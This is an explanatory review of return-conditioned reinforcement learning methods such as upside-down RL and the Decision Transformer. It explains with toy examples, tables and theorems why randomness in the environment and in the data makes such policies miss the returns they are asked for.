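# Do Return-Conditioned Policies Achieve the Return They Are Asked For?

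## What a return-conditioned policy is and what it means to meet a target

A return-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing an agent's actions based on its current situation and the total reward the user wants it to collect. Such policies are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents act step by step and receive numerical rewards. Most reinforcement learning methods search for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Return conditioning instead uses records of past behaviour to train a model that predicts each action from the situation and the amount of reward that followed. The user then supplies a target reward, and the model outputs the actions that tended to precede a reward of that size.

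One trained model can therefore perform at many levels, depending on the target return it is given. There can be good reasons to ask for less than the maximum. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), for example, uses a simulated medical benchmark called EpiCare to test whether changing the target makes the same policy treat patients more or less aggressively. Choosing a target is only useful if the return the policy achieves roughly matches it, but a policy can score well on a benchmark without matching its targets, for instance by producing its best behaviour whatever target it receives. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) treats high scores and agreement with the target as two separate objectives.

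### States, actions, rewards and a fixed dataset

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment produces a reward r and a new state. The reward and new state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of it. The return, R, is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the return-to-go at step t is the sum of the rewards still to come. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return, the average over very many episodes.

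In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of trajectories. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, it cannot try actions and see what happens. The trajectories may come from any policy, good or bad. The behaviour policy, β, is the policy or mixture of policies that produced them.

*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy world with four states as an illustration. From state s₀ the agent has two actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of 2 and leads to s₁, where the only action, a₃, gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Action a₂ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Both routes have a total return of 1, but the first takes two steps and the second takes one.

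### Upside-down reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed using rewards as input commands, of the form "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them. Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm, upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL).

The method begins by relabelling the data. The training program picks a stretch of a recorded trajectory, adds up its rewards and counts its steps. If the stretch earned 7 in 12 steps, the program labels its first action as a correct response, in that state, to the command "earn 7 in 12 steps". Whatever the agent was trying to do, its behaviour is an example of how to get the return it got. A short recording therefore provides many examples. Schmidhuber estimates that a single trial of 1,000 steps holds roughly half a million, one for each pair of start and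 end points.

For the toy world the relabelled examples fit in a small table.

| State | Commanded return | Commanded steps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

Next comes the behaviour function, which generalizes the table. Formally it is the conditional probability

B(a, s, dʳ, dʰ) = P(action = a | state = s, return over the next dʰ steps = dʳ),

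where dʳ is the desired return and dʰ the desired horizon. With few states one can estimate it by counting: of all recorded stretches that start in s, last dʰ steps and earn dʳ, what fraction began with a? In larger problems the count is slow, and for most commands there is no exact match in the data. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the recorded action from state and command, with the ordinary loss for classification. The network is not essential to the idea. Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, put random forests and other standard learners in its place and report that the tree-based ones performed about as well on three control tasks.

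At run time the user gives an initial command, and the program updates it after every step by subtracting the reward just received from the desired return and one from the desired horizon. For example, if the command at s₀ is "earn 1 in two steps", the table gives a₁, which has a reward of 2. The command is now "earn −1 in one step", and at s₁ the table gives a₃, which has a reward of −1. The total is 1, as commanded. The subtraction lets the agent respond to events. If it earns more than expected early on, the desired return for the rest of the episode is lower.

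Srivastava and colleagues train their agent on episodes it collects itself, rather than on a fixed dataset. The agent first acts at random to fill a memory of episodes, then alternates between training on the memory and collecting new episodes under commands for high returns. To set these commands, they compute the mean M and standard deviation S of the returns of the best episodes in memory, then draw the desired return uniformly between M and M + S. For evaluation, they set the desired return to M. The memory keeps only the highest-scoring episodes, which pushes the agent towards high returns. They acknowledge that the finished agent may therefore no longer follow commands for low returns reliably, because it saw examples of those only at the beginning.

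### The Decision Transformer

The training step of UDRL works just as well on data that someone else has collected. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) uses such data and treats each trajectory as a sequence. Each time step contributes a return-to-go, a state and an action, in that order. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reads the last K steps, or 3K items, and learns to predict the action that follows the latest state. To run the model, the user supplies a target return and the starting state. After the model outputs an action, the program subtracts the reward from the target and adds the new return-to-go and state to the sequence.

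The smaller of two differences from UDRL is that the command has no horizon, since the return-to-go always runs to the end of the episode. In the toy world, a target of 1 therefore fits both routes, and a perfectly trained model would choose between them in the proportions found in the data. It would meet the target either way, because both routes return 1.

The larger difference is that the Decision Transformer also takes earlier returns-to-go, states and actions as input, whereas UDRL, as Srivastava and colleagues implemented it, uses only the present state and command (plus a few stacked frames in one video game). When Chen and colleagues cut the Decision Transformer's history to a single step on Atari video games, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. They guess that the history reveals which of the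 many policies in the data the model is currently imitating. But in *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found that a plain two-layer network without history could match transformers on simulated locomotion, kitchen manipulation and maze tasks. They did not use Atari, so the two results need not conflict. The value of history probably depends on the task and on how mixed the data are.

Emmons and colleagues also describe the whole family of methods in a single framework. The label on a trajectory can be any outcome ω computed from it, such as the return, the average reward per remaining step (which they use), or a state that the agent later reached. Training always maximizes the probability of the recorded action given the state and ω. Much of the later work on meeting targets changes what ω is.

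What all these models are trying to learn has a compact form. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, consider the ideal case of unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. By Bayes' rule, the policy conditioned on a return g is then

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

with both probabilities on the right taken under the behaviour policy. So the trained policy is the old behaviour, reweighted. An action gains weight if episodes that contained it ended with return g more often than episodes from that state usually do. The Decision Transformer is the case where "state" includes the history. The formula has no term for whether the agent can bring g about by choosing a. It contains only how often the two went together.

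### How this differs from learning values

The usual alternative is to learn a value function. For a given policy, Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Many algorithms learn it by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for one state towards the reward received plus the current estimate for the next state. The agent then favours actions with high Q.

Srivastava and colleagues describe the behaviour function as the reverse of a value function, since it takes a return as input and outputs an action. They add that the two also use different kinds of return. A value function predicts the expected return, averaged over everything that might happen after the action, while a behaviour function takes the return that a single episode actually earned.

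The reasons for giving up value estimates are mainly practical. Temporal-difference learning builds estimates on other estimates (bootstrapping), which can become unstable when combined with neural networks and data from other policies. Supervised learning avoids this problem because its targets are fixed. It has also given promising results. Across nine datasets of simulated locomotion, Chen and colleagues report an average normalized score of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a strong value-based method for offline data.

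The case against return conditioning is that it lacks the guarantees of value methods, which under suitable conditions provably maximize expected return however random the environment is. Srivastava and colleagues concede that UDRL has no comparable guarantee. Brandfonbrener and colleagues later proved one for return conditioning, but under stronger assumptions, including that the environment is nearly deterministic. Value methods can also join the good part of one trajectory to the good part of another ("stitching"), which return-conditioned policies in general cannot do.

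The two traditions also define success differently. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good agent is one with the highest expected return, whereas Srivastava and colleagues write that a good agent in UDRL is one that can correctly follow many different commands. By that standard, the interesting experiment is to vary the requested return and measure the return the agent achieves.

### What the first experiments found

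Both of the original papers report this experiment. Srivastava and colleagues varied the initial command given to trained agents and averaged the return over 100 episodes for each command. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the correlation between commanded and obtained return was about 0.98 for one agent. This is a little surprising because the later stages of training had used mostly episodes with returns close to the maximum.

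Other agents followed commands less closely. On a version of LunarLander that gives all reward at the last step, Srivastava and colleagues compare two agents that differ only in the random seed used in training. One agent's obtained return rose with the commanded return. The other scored above 200, the level at which the task counts as solved, for most commands, and its score dropped only when the command was very low. A correlation of 0.98 between commanded and obtained return also doesn't show that the two match, because a policy that always delivered exactly half the commanded return would have a correlation of 1.

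Returns were hard to control precisely in TakeCover, a game in which the agent dodges fireballs and earns 1 for every step it survives. Monsters appear at random places and shoot in random directions, and the game gets harder as it goes on. Srivastava and colleagues found that returns under 200 were not achievable, and that commanding a higher return mostly widened the spread of returns rather than raising the mean.

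Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range on Atari games and on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Target and average obtained return were highly correlated on every task. On Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker, the obtained returns nearly equaled the targets, which is much better evidence that the policy meets its target than a correlation is. On Seaquest, targets beyond the best episode in the data still had some effect. Even on Pong the match was not exact, with a mean score of 17.1 for a target of 20 in the main benchmark runs.

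Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that most offline benchmarks, including Atari and the MuJoCo locomotion tasks (the simulated robots), are deterministic or close to it. In a deterministic environment, actions that once earned 50 from a given start will earn 50 again, so a policy that imitates them well will hit the target. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation commands assume an observed return is repeatable with high probability, and that this assumption fails in arbitrarily random environments. They suggest that mild randomness may do little harm because the agent sees the actual state and reward after each step and can correct course. Policies followed the requested return least closely in TakeCover, the task with the most conspicuous randomness. This is consistent with the concern about randomness, though the game's rising difficulty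 could explain part of the result.

### Three ways to meet a target

The curves in these experiments show returns averaged over episodes. A user who sets a target of 50 might care about the average, but might also want each episode to return close to 50, or want a good chance of getting at least 50. When nothing is random, these aims are nearly the same. Otherwise they differ, so it helps to name each one. Below, g is the target and R is the return of an episode run under it.

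*Consistency* means that the expected return equals the target (E[R] = g). Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this notion when they bound how far the expected return can fall below the target. Schmidhuber also relies on it when he suggests that in probabilistic environments the command should represent a desired expected reward, with the training labels changed to match.

*Per-episode accuracy* means that each episode's return is close to the target, so that E|R − g| is small. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification* reports the mean absolute error between target and realized returns. Such a figure measures consistency instead if one averages the returns of many episodes before taking the error. Paster and colleagues score a policy by the expected distance between the goal and what the trajectory achieved, and call a goal "consistently achievable" if that distance is zero. Despite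 the name, this requires the strictest per-episode accuracy when the goal is a raw return.

*Reaching a threshold* means that the return is at least the target with high probability: P(R ≥ g) ≥ 1 − δ for some small δ. Schmidhuber's report includes a command of this type, in which an extra input switches the meaning from "this much" to "more than this much". The training program labels past behaviour with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the return it earned. These labels are true of the recorded episodes, but they don't show how often the same actions would exceed those amounts again, so they can't by themselves establish that the probability is high.

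Per-episode accuracy implies approximate consistency, because |E[R] − g| is at most E|R − g|. It also makes large shortfalls rare, because the chance of missing the target by c or more is at most E|R − g| / c. But it does not imply reaching the threshold, since a policy whose return is always slightly below the target is very accurate but never reaches it.

Consistency implies neither of the others, as we can show by changing only the reward for a₂ in the four-state world. Action a₂ now gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of always giving 1. The longer route through a₁ and a₃ still gives exactly 1.

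| Policy | Target g | Expected return | Expected miss, E\|R − g\| | P(R ≥ g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always toss the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always take the longer route | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take the longer route | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The policy that tosses the coin is perfectly consistent with a target of 1, but it never earns 1 in any episode. A plot of average return against target would not distinguish it from the policy that takes the longer route. The last row shows the opposite pattern. With a target of 0, the sure route always reaches the threshold but also overshoots it.

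Squared error makes the source of the miss visible:

E[(R − g)²] = (E[R] − g)² + Var(R).

The first term is the failure of consistency and the second is the spread of returns. Better training may remove the first, but the environment sets a minimum for the second, which is sometimes high. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the example of an environment with one action, which gives a return of 1 with small probability ε and 0 otherwise. If the target is 1, the only possible policy has an expected return of ε, so no method can do better. They conclude that the goal of achieving a specific return is incompatible with stochastic environments. That seems right as a general statement about per-episode accuracy, although a stochastic environment can still contain a sure way to reach a particular return, as the longer route shows.

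Which of the three definitions a trained policy meets depends partly on the labels in its training data. Under Schmidhuber's expected-reward labels, tossing the coin counts as an example of earning 1 in one step, so the policy responds to that command by tossing the coin, which is consistent but inaccurate every time. If the labels are the returns actually recorded, episodes with the coin are labelled 0 or 2, never 1, so a target of 1 for the episode leads to the sure route and satisfies all three definitions. With a target of 2, however, the policy imitates the only episodes that returned 2, which are those where the coin fell well. It therefore tosses the coin every time, and its average return is 1.

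## Why luck in the data makes the policy miss its target

The policy that tosses the coin when asked for a return of 2 has learned its data perfectly. It misses the target because of what return conditioning estimates, and other policies can miss in the same way wherever the return depends partly on chance.

### What the policy learns with unlimited data

With unlimited data, the policy copies the mix of actions found among the recorded episodes that passed through state s and ended with return g. The behaviour policy takes action a and then gets g with probability β(a | s) · P(g | s, a). Dividing by the overall chance of g gives the reweighting formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues:

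π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

This correctly identifies which action was probably taken, given that the episode ended with g, but the user wants to know which action will bring g about. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes the mismatch as using a prediction objective when a control objective is needed.

The formula differs from a controller designed to achieve g in two ways. Suppose the behaviour policy takes two actions equally often, and one of them produces g every time while the other produces it half the time. The controller would always take the reliable action, but the formula only makes it twice as likely as the other. The formula also ignores what happens when an action fails to produce g, so an action that produces g half the time gets the same weight whether its other outcome is a near miss or a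 disaster.

The factor β alone can make the policy fall far short of its target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which the only possible returns are 0 and 1. With their parameter set to 1%, a good action has a 99% chance of earning 1 but makes up only 1% of the data, while a bad action has a 1% chance of earning 1 and makes up the other 99%. Each action therefore accounts for half of the episodes that earn 1, so a policy given a target of 1 takes each action half the time. It earns 0.5 on average, where the good action alone would earn 0.99. Changing the target doesn't help, because the only alternative is 0.

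### A gambling task with a safe option

Paster and colleagues use a task with one decision and three actions. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time.

| Action | Reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| a₁ | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| a₂ | always 1 | 1 |

Suppose the user sets a target of 1, which is the best average anyone can achieve here. Action a₀ never returns 1, a₁ does so half the time and a₂ always does. The overall frequency of a return of 1 in the data is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2. The formula then gives

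π(a₁ | g = 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3,

π(a₂ | g = 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/2) = 2/3.

The policy therefore takes the losing gamble a third of the time, and its expected return is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17.

The policy misses a target that one of the available actions always meets. Repeating the calculation for the other returns in the data shows how the policy does on those targets.

| Target | What the policy does | Expected return | Chance of exactly the target |
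|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | always a₀ | −5.0 | 1/2 |
| −6 | always a₁ | −2.5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | a₁ a third of the time, otherwise a₂ | −0.17 | 5/6 |
| 5 | always a₀ | −5.0 | 1/2 |

None of the four targets is consistent. The policy earns more than the low targets and less than the high one. When told to earn −15, it averages ten points more than that. Targets of −15 and 5 produce identical behaviour, because both returns come only from a₀. Raising the target from 1 to 5 lowers the average return by almost five points, and lowering it from 1 to −15 makes the policy take a₀, the most volatile action. No target makes the policy take a₂ every time.

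The result also depends on the behaviour policy that produced the data. If that policy had taken a₁ in 90% of episodes and the other two actions in 5% each, nine tenths of the episodes that returned 1 would be lucky plays of a₁. With the target still at 1, the expected return would fall to −2.15.

These figures are theoretical limits, but trained networks come close to them. Paster and colleagues trained a transformer policy on 100,000 steps from the random behaviour policy. Its best average return was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three random seeds. Conservative Q-Learning, the value-based method, scored 1.0 on the same task.

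Conditioning on a target of 5 gives a lower average return than acting at random, which averages −2.17. This is consistent with a theorem in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which states that exactly imitating the actions that preceded success never lowers the success rate, because the theorem treats success as a yes-or-no event. If success means a return of exactly 5, the random policy succeeds in 1/6 of episodes and the conditioned policy in 1/2, so the success rate triples even though the average return falls. Conditioning therefore helps a user who cares only about hitting 5, but not one who took the target as a forecast of the average return.

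Even when only success matters, the improvement can be tiny. Russo gives an example with two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a behaviour policy that takes them equally often. Success depends almost entirely on luck, so the successful episodes contain almost the same mix of actions as the failed ones. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

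### A rare win and a sure payment

The gambling task mixes good and bad actions under a single target. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a lottery in which the highest return in the data comes only from luck. Action a₁ returns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while a₂ always returns 10. Only a₁ precedes a return of 100, so a policy with a target of 100 always takes it. The policy's expected return is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is a hundredth of the target and a tenth of what a₂ returns.

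*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a high target favours actions whose returns have a high upper tail rather than a high expectation. In the lottery, the 99 losses for every win do not affect what the policy does at a target of 100, because they are labelled 0 and so only affect what it does at a target of 0.

Here the user could fix the problem by asking for 10, since only a₂ leads to that return. But this requires knowing which returns the agent can repeat, and the user can't tell that from a list of recorded returns. Asking for the best achievable average doesn't work in general either. In the gambling task that average is 1, and the policy still gambles when given a target of 1.

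### How selecting by return changes the apparent environment

With a single decision one can see the error directly in the table. In longer episodes it helps to write out the probability of a trajectory. Let h be the history up to the present state. Among recorded episodes that ended with return g, each step contributes two factors:

P(a | h, g) · P(r, s′ | h, a, g).

The policy learns and reproduces the first factor, the choice of action. The second factor describes how the environment responded in those episodes. At run time, the environment instead responds according to P(r, s′ | h, a), which doesn't depend on g because the user's choice of target has no effect on the environment.

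Among the episodes of the gambling task that returned 1, a₁ paid 1 every time. If it always did so in the real environment, the policy would earn exactly 1, even though it chooses a₁ a third of the time. The policy falls short only because a₁ actually pays half the time. Paster and colleagues note that no policy could generate this selected set of episodes in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat them as expert demonstrations. Russo explains that conditioning on success selects for lucky draws as well as for actions, and imitation can't recreate the luck.

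Yang and colleagues distinguish chance that the agent controls, such as the behaviour policy's random choice of actions, from chance in the environment, which the agent doesn't control. A return reflects both kinds. Random choices of action do no harm, since the new policy can choose the same actions on purpose. Yang and colleagues therefore aim to select among actions while averaging over whatever the environment might do.

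Srivastava and colleagues hoped that an agent could correct for mild randomness, because the program updates the command after each reward. That helps if later actions can make up for a bad draw. In the gambling task and the lottery, the episode is over by the time the result is known. In longer episodes, the updated command still specifies a particular return, so the policy again favours actions that achieved that return with the help of luck.

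### Why more data or a larger model doesn't help

The calculations above assume unlimited data and a perfect model, so training a real model on more data would bring its return closer to −0.17, not to 1. Paster and colleagues tested this by training agents on different amounts of data. They report on their project page that the return-conditioned agent did not improve with more data, while their alternative, which conditions on averages, did.

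More data can lower the return a policy earns if the user asks for the highest return in the dataset, as is common practice. Suppose the lottery data contain 50 plays of a₁ and some plays of a₂. There is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 plays won. In that case the highest recorded return is 10, and a policy asked for 10 will take a₂ and earn it. With 1,000 plays of a₁, the data almost certainly include a win, so the highest return is 100. A policy asked for 100 earns 1 on average, a tenth of what it earns when the data contain no win, even though the larger dataset represents the lottery more accurately.

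The data contain everything a better method would need. By averaging over outcomes, value-based methods in effect count how often a₁ lost. Return conditioning instead sorts the winning and losing plays under different targets before it learns from them, and a larger network trained on the same labels would reproduce the same sorting.

Eysenbach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a related fault. When the data come from an agent that was already pursuing several goals, relabelling pools all its actions in a given state, regardless of its goal at the time. Reweighting then improves on the pooled behaviour, but may not match the original goal-specific behaviour. In their example, which has one state and two tasks, the final policies score about 13% below the ones that produced the data. They point out that larger datasets and more powerful models can't remove the problem, because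 it lies in the distributions themselves.

### The causal account

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces errors of this kind to the difference between seeing an action and performing one. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize, worth 1, and another holds a frog, worth −1. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert chose and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

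An onlooker who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is in box 1, so the model correctly predicts a prize after every recorded choice. When the model chooses instead, it opens each box with probability 1/2, because the expert opened each one half the time. It still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The calculation uses the model's own action as evidence about the world, as if someone who knew where the prize was had chosen it.

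The policy also misses its target in this example. Every recorded episode returned 1, so a return-conditioned policy with a target of 1 copies the expert's frequencies, finds the prize half the time, and averages 0. The expert needed no luck, but information hidden from the agent has the same effect as a coin toss, because in both cases the agent can't see what determines the outcome.

Causal inference has a notation for the distinction. P(x | a) is the probability of x after one observes a, and P(x | do(a)) is its probability after one sets a from outside, regardless of what normally causes a. In the box example,

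P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1,

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

A policy that chooses its own actions should use the first kind of probability for what it observes and the second kind for its actions. Calculating the second kind requires assumptions about what causes what, because the recorded frequencies alone don't determine it.

The error can build up in a model that takes its own past actions as input, as the Decision Transformer does. Ortega and colleagues simulate an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm starts by pulling one at random. If it counts that pull as the expert's, the arm's odds of being the best, against any other arm, rise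 sixfold, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often. If the pull doesn't pay, those odds fall by only a factor of three, so the imitator favours the arm twice as strongly as before, even though it lost. In two of the three sample runs, the imitator settled mostly on a wrong arm. When the calculation treated past pulls as interventions, all three runs moved towards the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why repeated losses didn't correct the wrong choice.

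Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to goals and returns. When a user sets a target of 1, the model's calculation treats "the return was 1" as an observed fact, although the user only chose it. In the gambling task, this implies that if the action was a₁, the machine must have paid. The false information enters slightly differently than in the box example. Nobody in the gambling data knew whether the machine would pay, so the choice of a₁ carries no information about that unless it is combined with a return of 1.

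They also state that even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions and observations wouldn't solve the problem, because the hidden factor influenced how the sequences came about. If an expert is available during training, asking what the expert would have done after each of the model's own actions removes the bias. This isn't possible with a fixed dataset, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning an adaptive policy from such data as an open problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) concludes more broadly that being able to predict a capable expert usually doesn't make a model an equally capable agent.

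The causal account also implies that the error can be small. If the observations reveal the hidden factor, the action adds no information about it, so observing the action and intervening on it give the same answer. For example, a glass box would solve the prize problem because the agent could see what is inside.

### Why the standard benchmarks hid the problem

In a deterministic environment, the history and the action fix the next reward and state. Knowing the final return then adds nothing, and

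P(r, s′ | h, a, g) = P(r, s′ | h, a).

When each action has only one possible result, selecting episodes by return doesn't change how the environment appears to behave. Russo gives the example of text generation, where adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text. A random starting position does no harm, because the policy receives that position as input before it acts.

Chen and colleagues found close agreement between target and return on several of the Atari games and simulated robots. Because these have so little randomness, that agreement is little evidence about tasks such as driving or conversation, where much of what happens next is outside the agent's control or view.

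Besides the gambling task, Paster and colleagues built two harder tasks that involve chance. In the board game Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% probability of not playing in the rightmost column. Some of the recorded wins therefore depended on the opponent leaving that column alone, and a policy that imitates those wins sometimes makes moves that work only if the opponent does so again. In a modified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent wins by creating a tile worth 128, and the data mix skilled wins with lucky ones. The best possible average score is 1.0 on both tasks. At its best target, return conditioning reached 0.8 on Connect Four and 0.57 on 2048. Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method that averages over luck, did worse on Connect Four (0.61) but better on 2048 (0.7). Luck therefore isn't the only thing that limits these agents, and a method that handles it correctly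 in principle can still score lower because of other errors.

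## Checking whether the environment and the data allow the target to be met

Luck does little harm if it is rare and the data contain plenty of episodes that reached the target without luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise with a theorem that bounds how far a policy's expected return can fall below its target. A user can estimate the quantities in the theorem, at least roughly, before training a model.

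### A limit on the shortfall

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, so the policy is exactly the reweighted behaviour policy described earlier. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and each episode has H steps, so the return is at most H. The theorem also has three further conditions.

- Return coverage. From every starting state, the behaviour policy produces the target return with probability at least α. If α is 0.1, at least one recorded episode in ten ended with exactly the target.
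- Near-determinism. Each action in each state has a usual result, meaning one particular reward and one particular next state. Anything else happens with probability at most ε. The starting state can be as random as one likes.
- A falling target. After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received. UDRL and the Decision Transformer already do this by subtraction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this condition "consistency", but it is different from the consistency defined earlier, where the expected return equals the target.

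If g is the target and J(π) the policy's expected return, then

E[g] − J(π) ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The average on the left is over starting states, in case the user sets a different target for each.

To see why this holds, suppose first that ε is 0. At each step, the reweighting multiplies the behaviour policy's probability of an action by the chance of meeting the target after the action, divided by the chance before it. In a deterministic environment, the chance after one action equals the chance before the next, so these terms cancel along the episode. A sequence of actions that earns the target ends up with its probability under the behaviour policy divided by the overall chance of meeting the target, and any other sequence has probability zero. The policy therefore follows only sequences that earn exactly g, and the shortfall is zero for any positive α.

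When ε is positive, luck can affect both the training data and the policy's results at run time. In the data, an action that normally leads away from the target may still reach it with probability up to ε. Selecting the episodes that met the target divides this probability by a number that could be as small as α, so each step adds at most ε/α to the chance of following a sequence that doesn't normally earn g. At run time, the environment may also depart from its usual behaviour, which adds at most 2ε per step in the proof. Over H steps, the chance of a miss is at most εH(1/α + 2), and a miss lowers the return by at most H.

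This argument includes every episode that misses the target in either direction, so the same limit applies to E|R − g|, the expected miss per episode, although the theorem covers only the shortfall in the average return.

The bound is strict about randomness, especially in long episodes.

| H | α | ε | Largest shortfall the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
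| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10.2 (rules nothing out) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 12 (rules nothing out) |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 120 (rules nothing out) |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1.2 |

No policy can fall short by more than H, so the bound is informative only if it is below H. Since α is at most 1, the bound is at least 3εH², so ε must be below 1/(3H). For an episode of 1,000 steps, that means fewer than one unusual result in 3,000 steps.

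A policy may still reach its target when the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The proof assumes that every departure from the usual result causes the worst possible loss, but a robot that slips once may recover. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting the policy's return.

The theorem also guarantees that the trained policy comes within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the best expected return, and is optimal when there is no randomness, if the user asks for what the best policy would earn when every action has its usual result. This requires the user to know that return and the behaviour policy to have produced it. Štrupl and Szehr (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, also prove near-optimal behaviour when transitions are close enough to deterministic.

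### Three cases where the bound is nearly exact

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three one-step examples to show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The first is the earlier environment, where the only action returns 1 with probability ε. A target of 1 therefore has coverage ε, and the shortfall is 1 − ε.

The second example adds a better choice, a safe action that always gives a return of 1 − ε. The risky action gives a return of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, and the behaviour policy takes each action half the time. Only the risky action leads to a return of 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always takes it. If ε is 0.01, asking for 1 instead of 0.99 lowers the expected return from 0.99 to 0.01. As in the lottery, the user can fix this by lowering the target.

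The third example is the two-armed bandit from the previous section, where the policy takes each arm half the time. If we write the 1% in that example as ε, the good arm makes up a fraction ε of the data and the bad arm gives a reward with probability ε. The policy splits evenly between the arms however small ε is, so an environment can be almost deterministic and still leave the policy with half the return it was asked for. Lowering the target doesn't help. With ε at 0.01 and a target of 0, the policy takes the good arm about once in 10,000 episodes and gets a return of 0.01.

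Making the environment less random here also reduces coverage, because a return of 1 has probability 2ε(1 − ε) in the data. Half of those wins are lucky ones from the bad arm. If the behaviour policy had instead taken each arm half the time, with ε = 0.01, 99% of the wins would come from the good arm and the return-conditioned policy would earn 0.98. The table compares the bound with the actual shortfall for a target of 1 and the same ε.

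| Example | α | Bound | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Safe and risky action | 0.005 | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.0198 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| Two-armed bandit, balanced data | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The last row differs from the third only in the data. In a one-step task, ε/α is the largest share of episodes meeting the target that could have done so by luck, and the policy imitates those episodes as closely as the others. So when few episodes in the data meet the target, the policy may miss it even in an environment with very little randomness.

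### What a finite dataset adds

A model trained on finite data only approximates the reweighted policy. For the additional loss, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove the bound

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (C/α)H²√(2L),

where π̂ is the trained policy. L measures how far its action probabilities are from the correct ones, averaged over the data (it is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions). C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the behaviour policy did. Coverage now has to hold at every state, for whatever remains of the target there.

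The factor C/α appears because training minimizes the average error over all states and returns in the data, while the user cares about one return and the states the policy visits when asked for it. If a tenth of the data has the target return, the error on that tenth could be ten times the average without being visible in the training loss.

With N trajectories, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. One of the two square roots in this rate comes from converting KL divergence into lost return, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether the error really shrinks this slowly or the proof gives a looser bound than necessary. The value-based analysis they compare it with has a rate of 1/√N for an algorithm that can't be run efficiently, and 1/N^(1/5) for a practical one. The clearer disadvantage of return conditioning is the factor 1/α,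 which value-based methods don't have.

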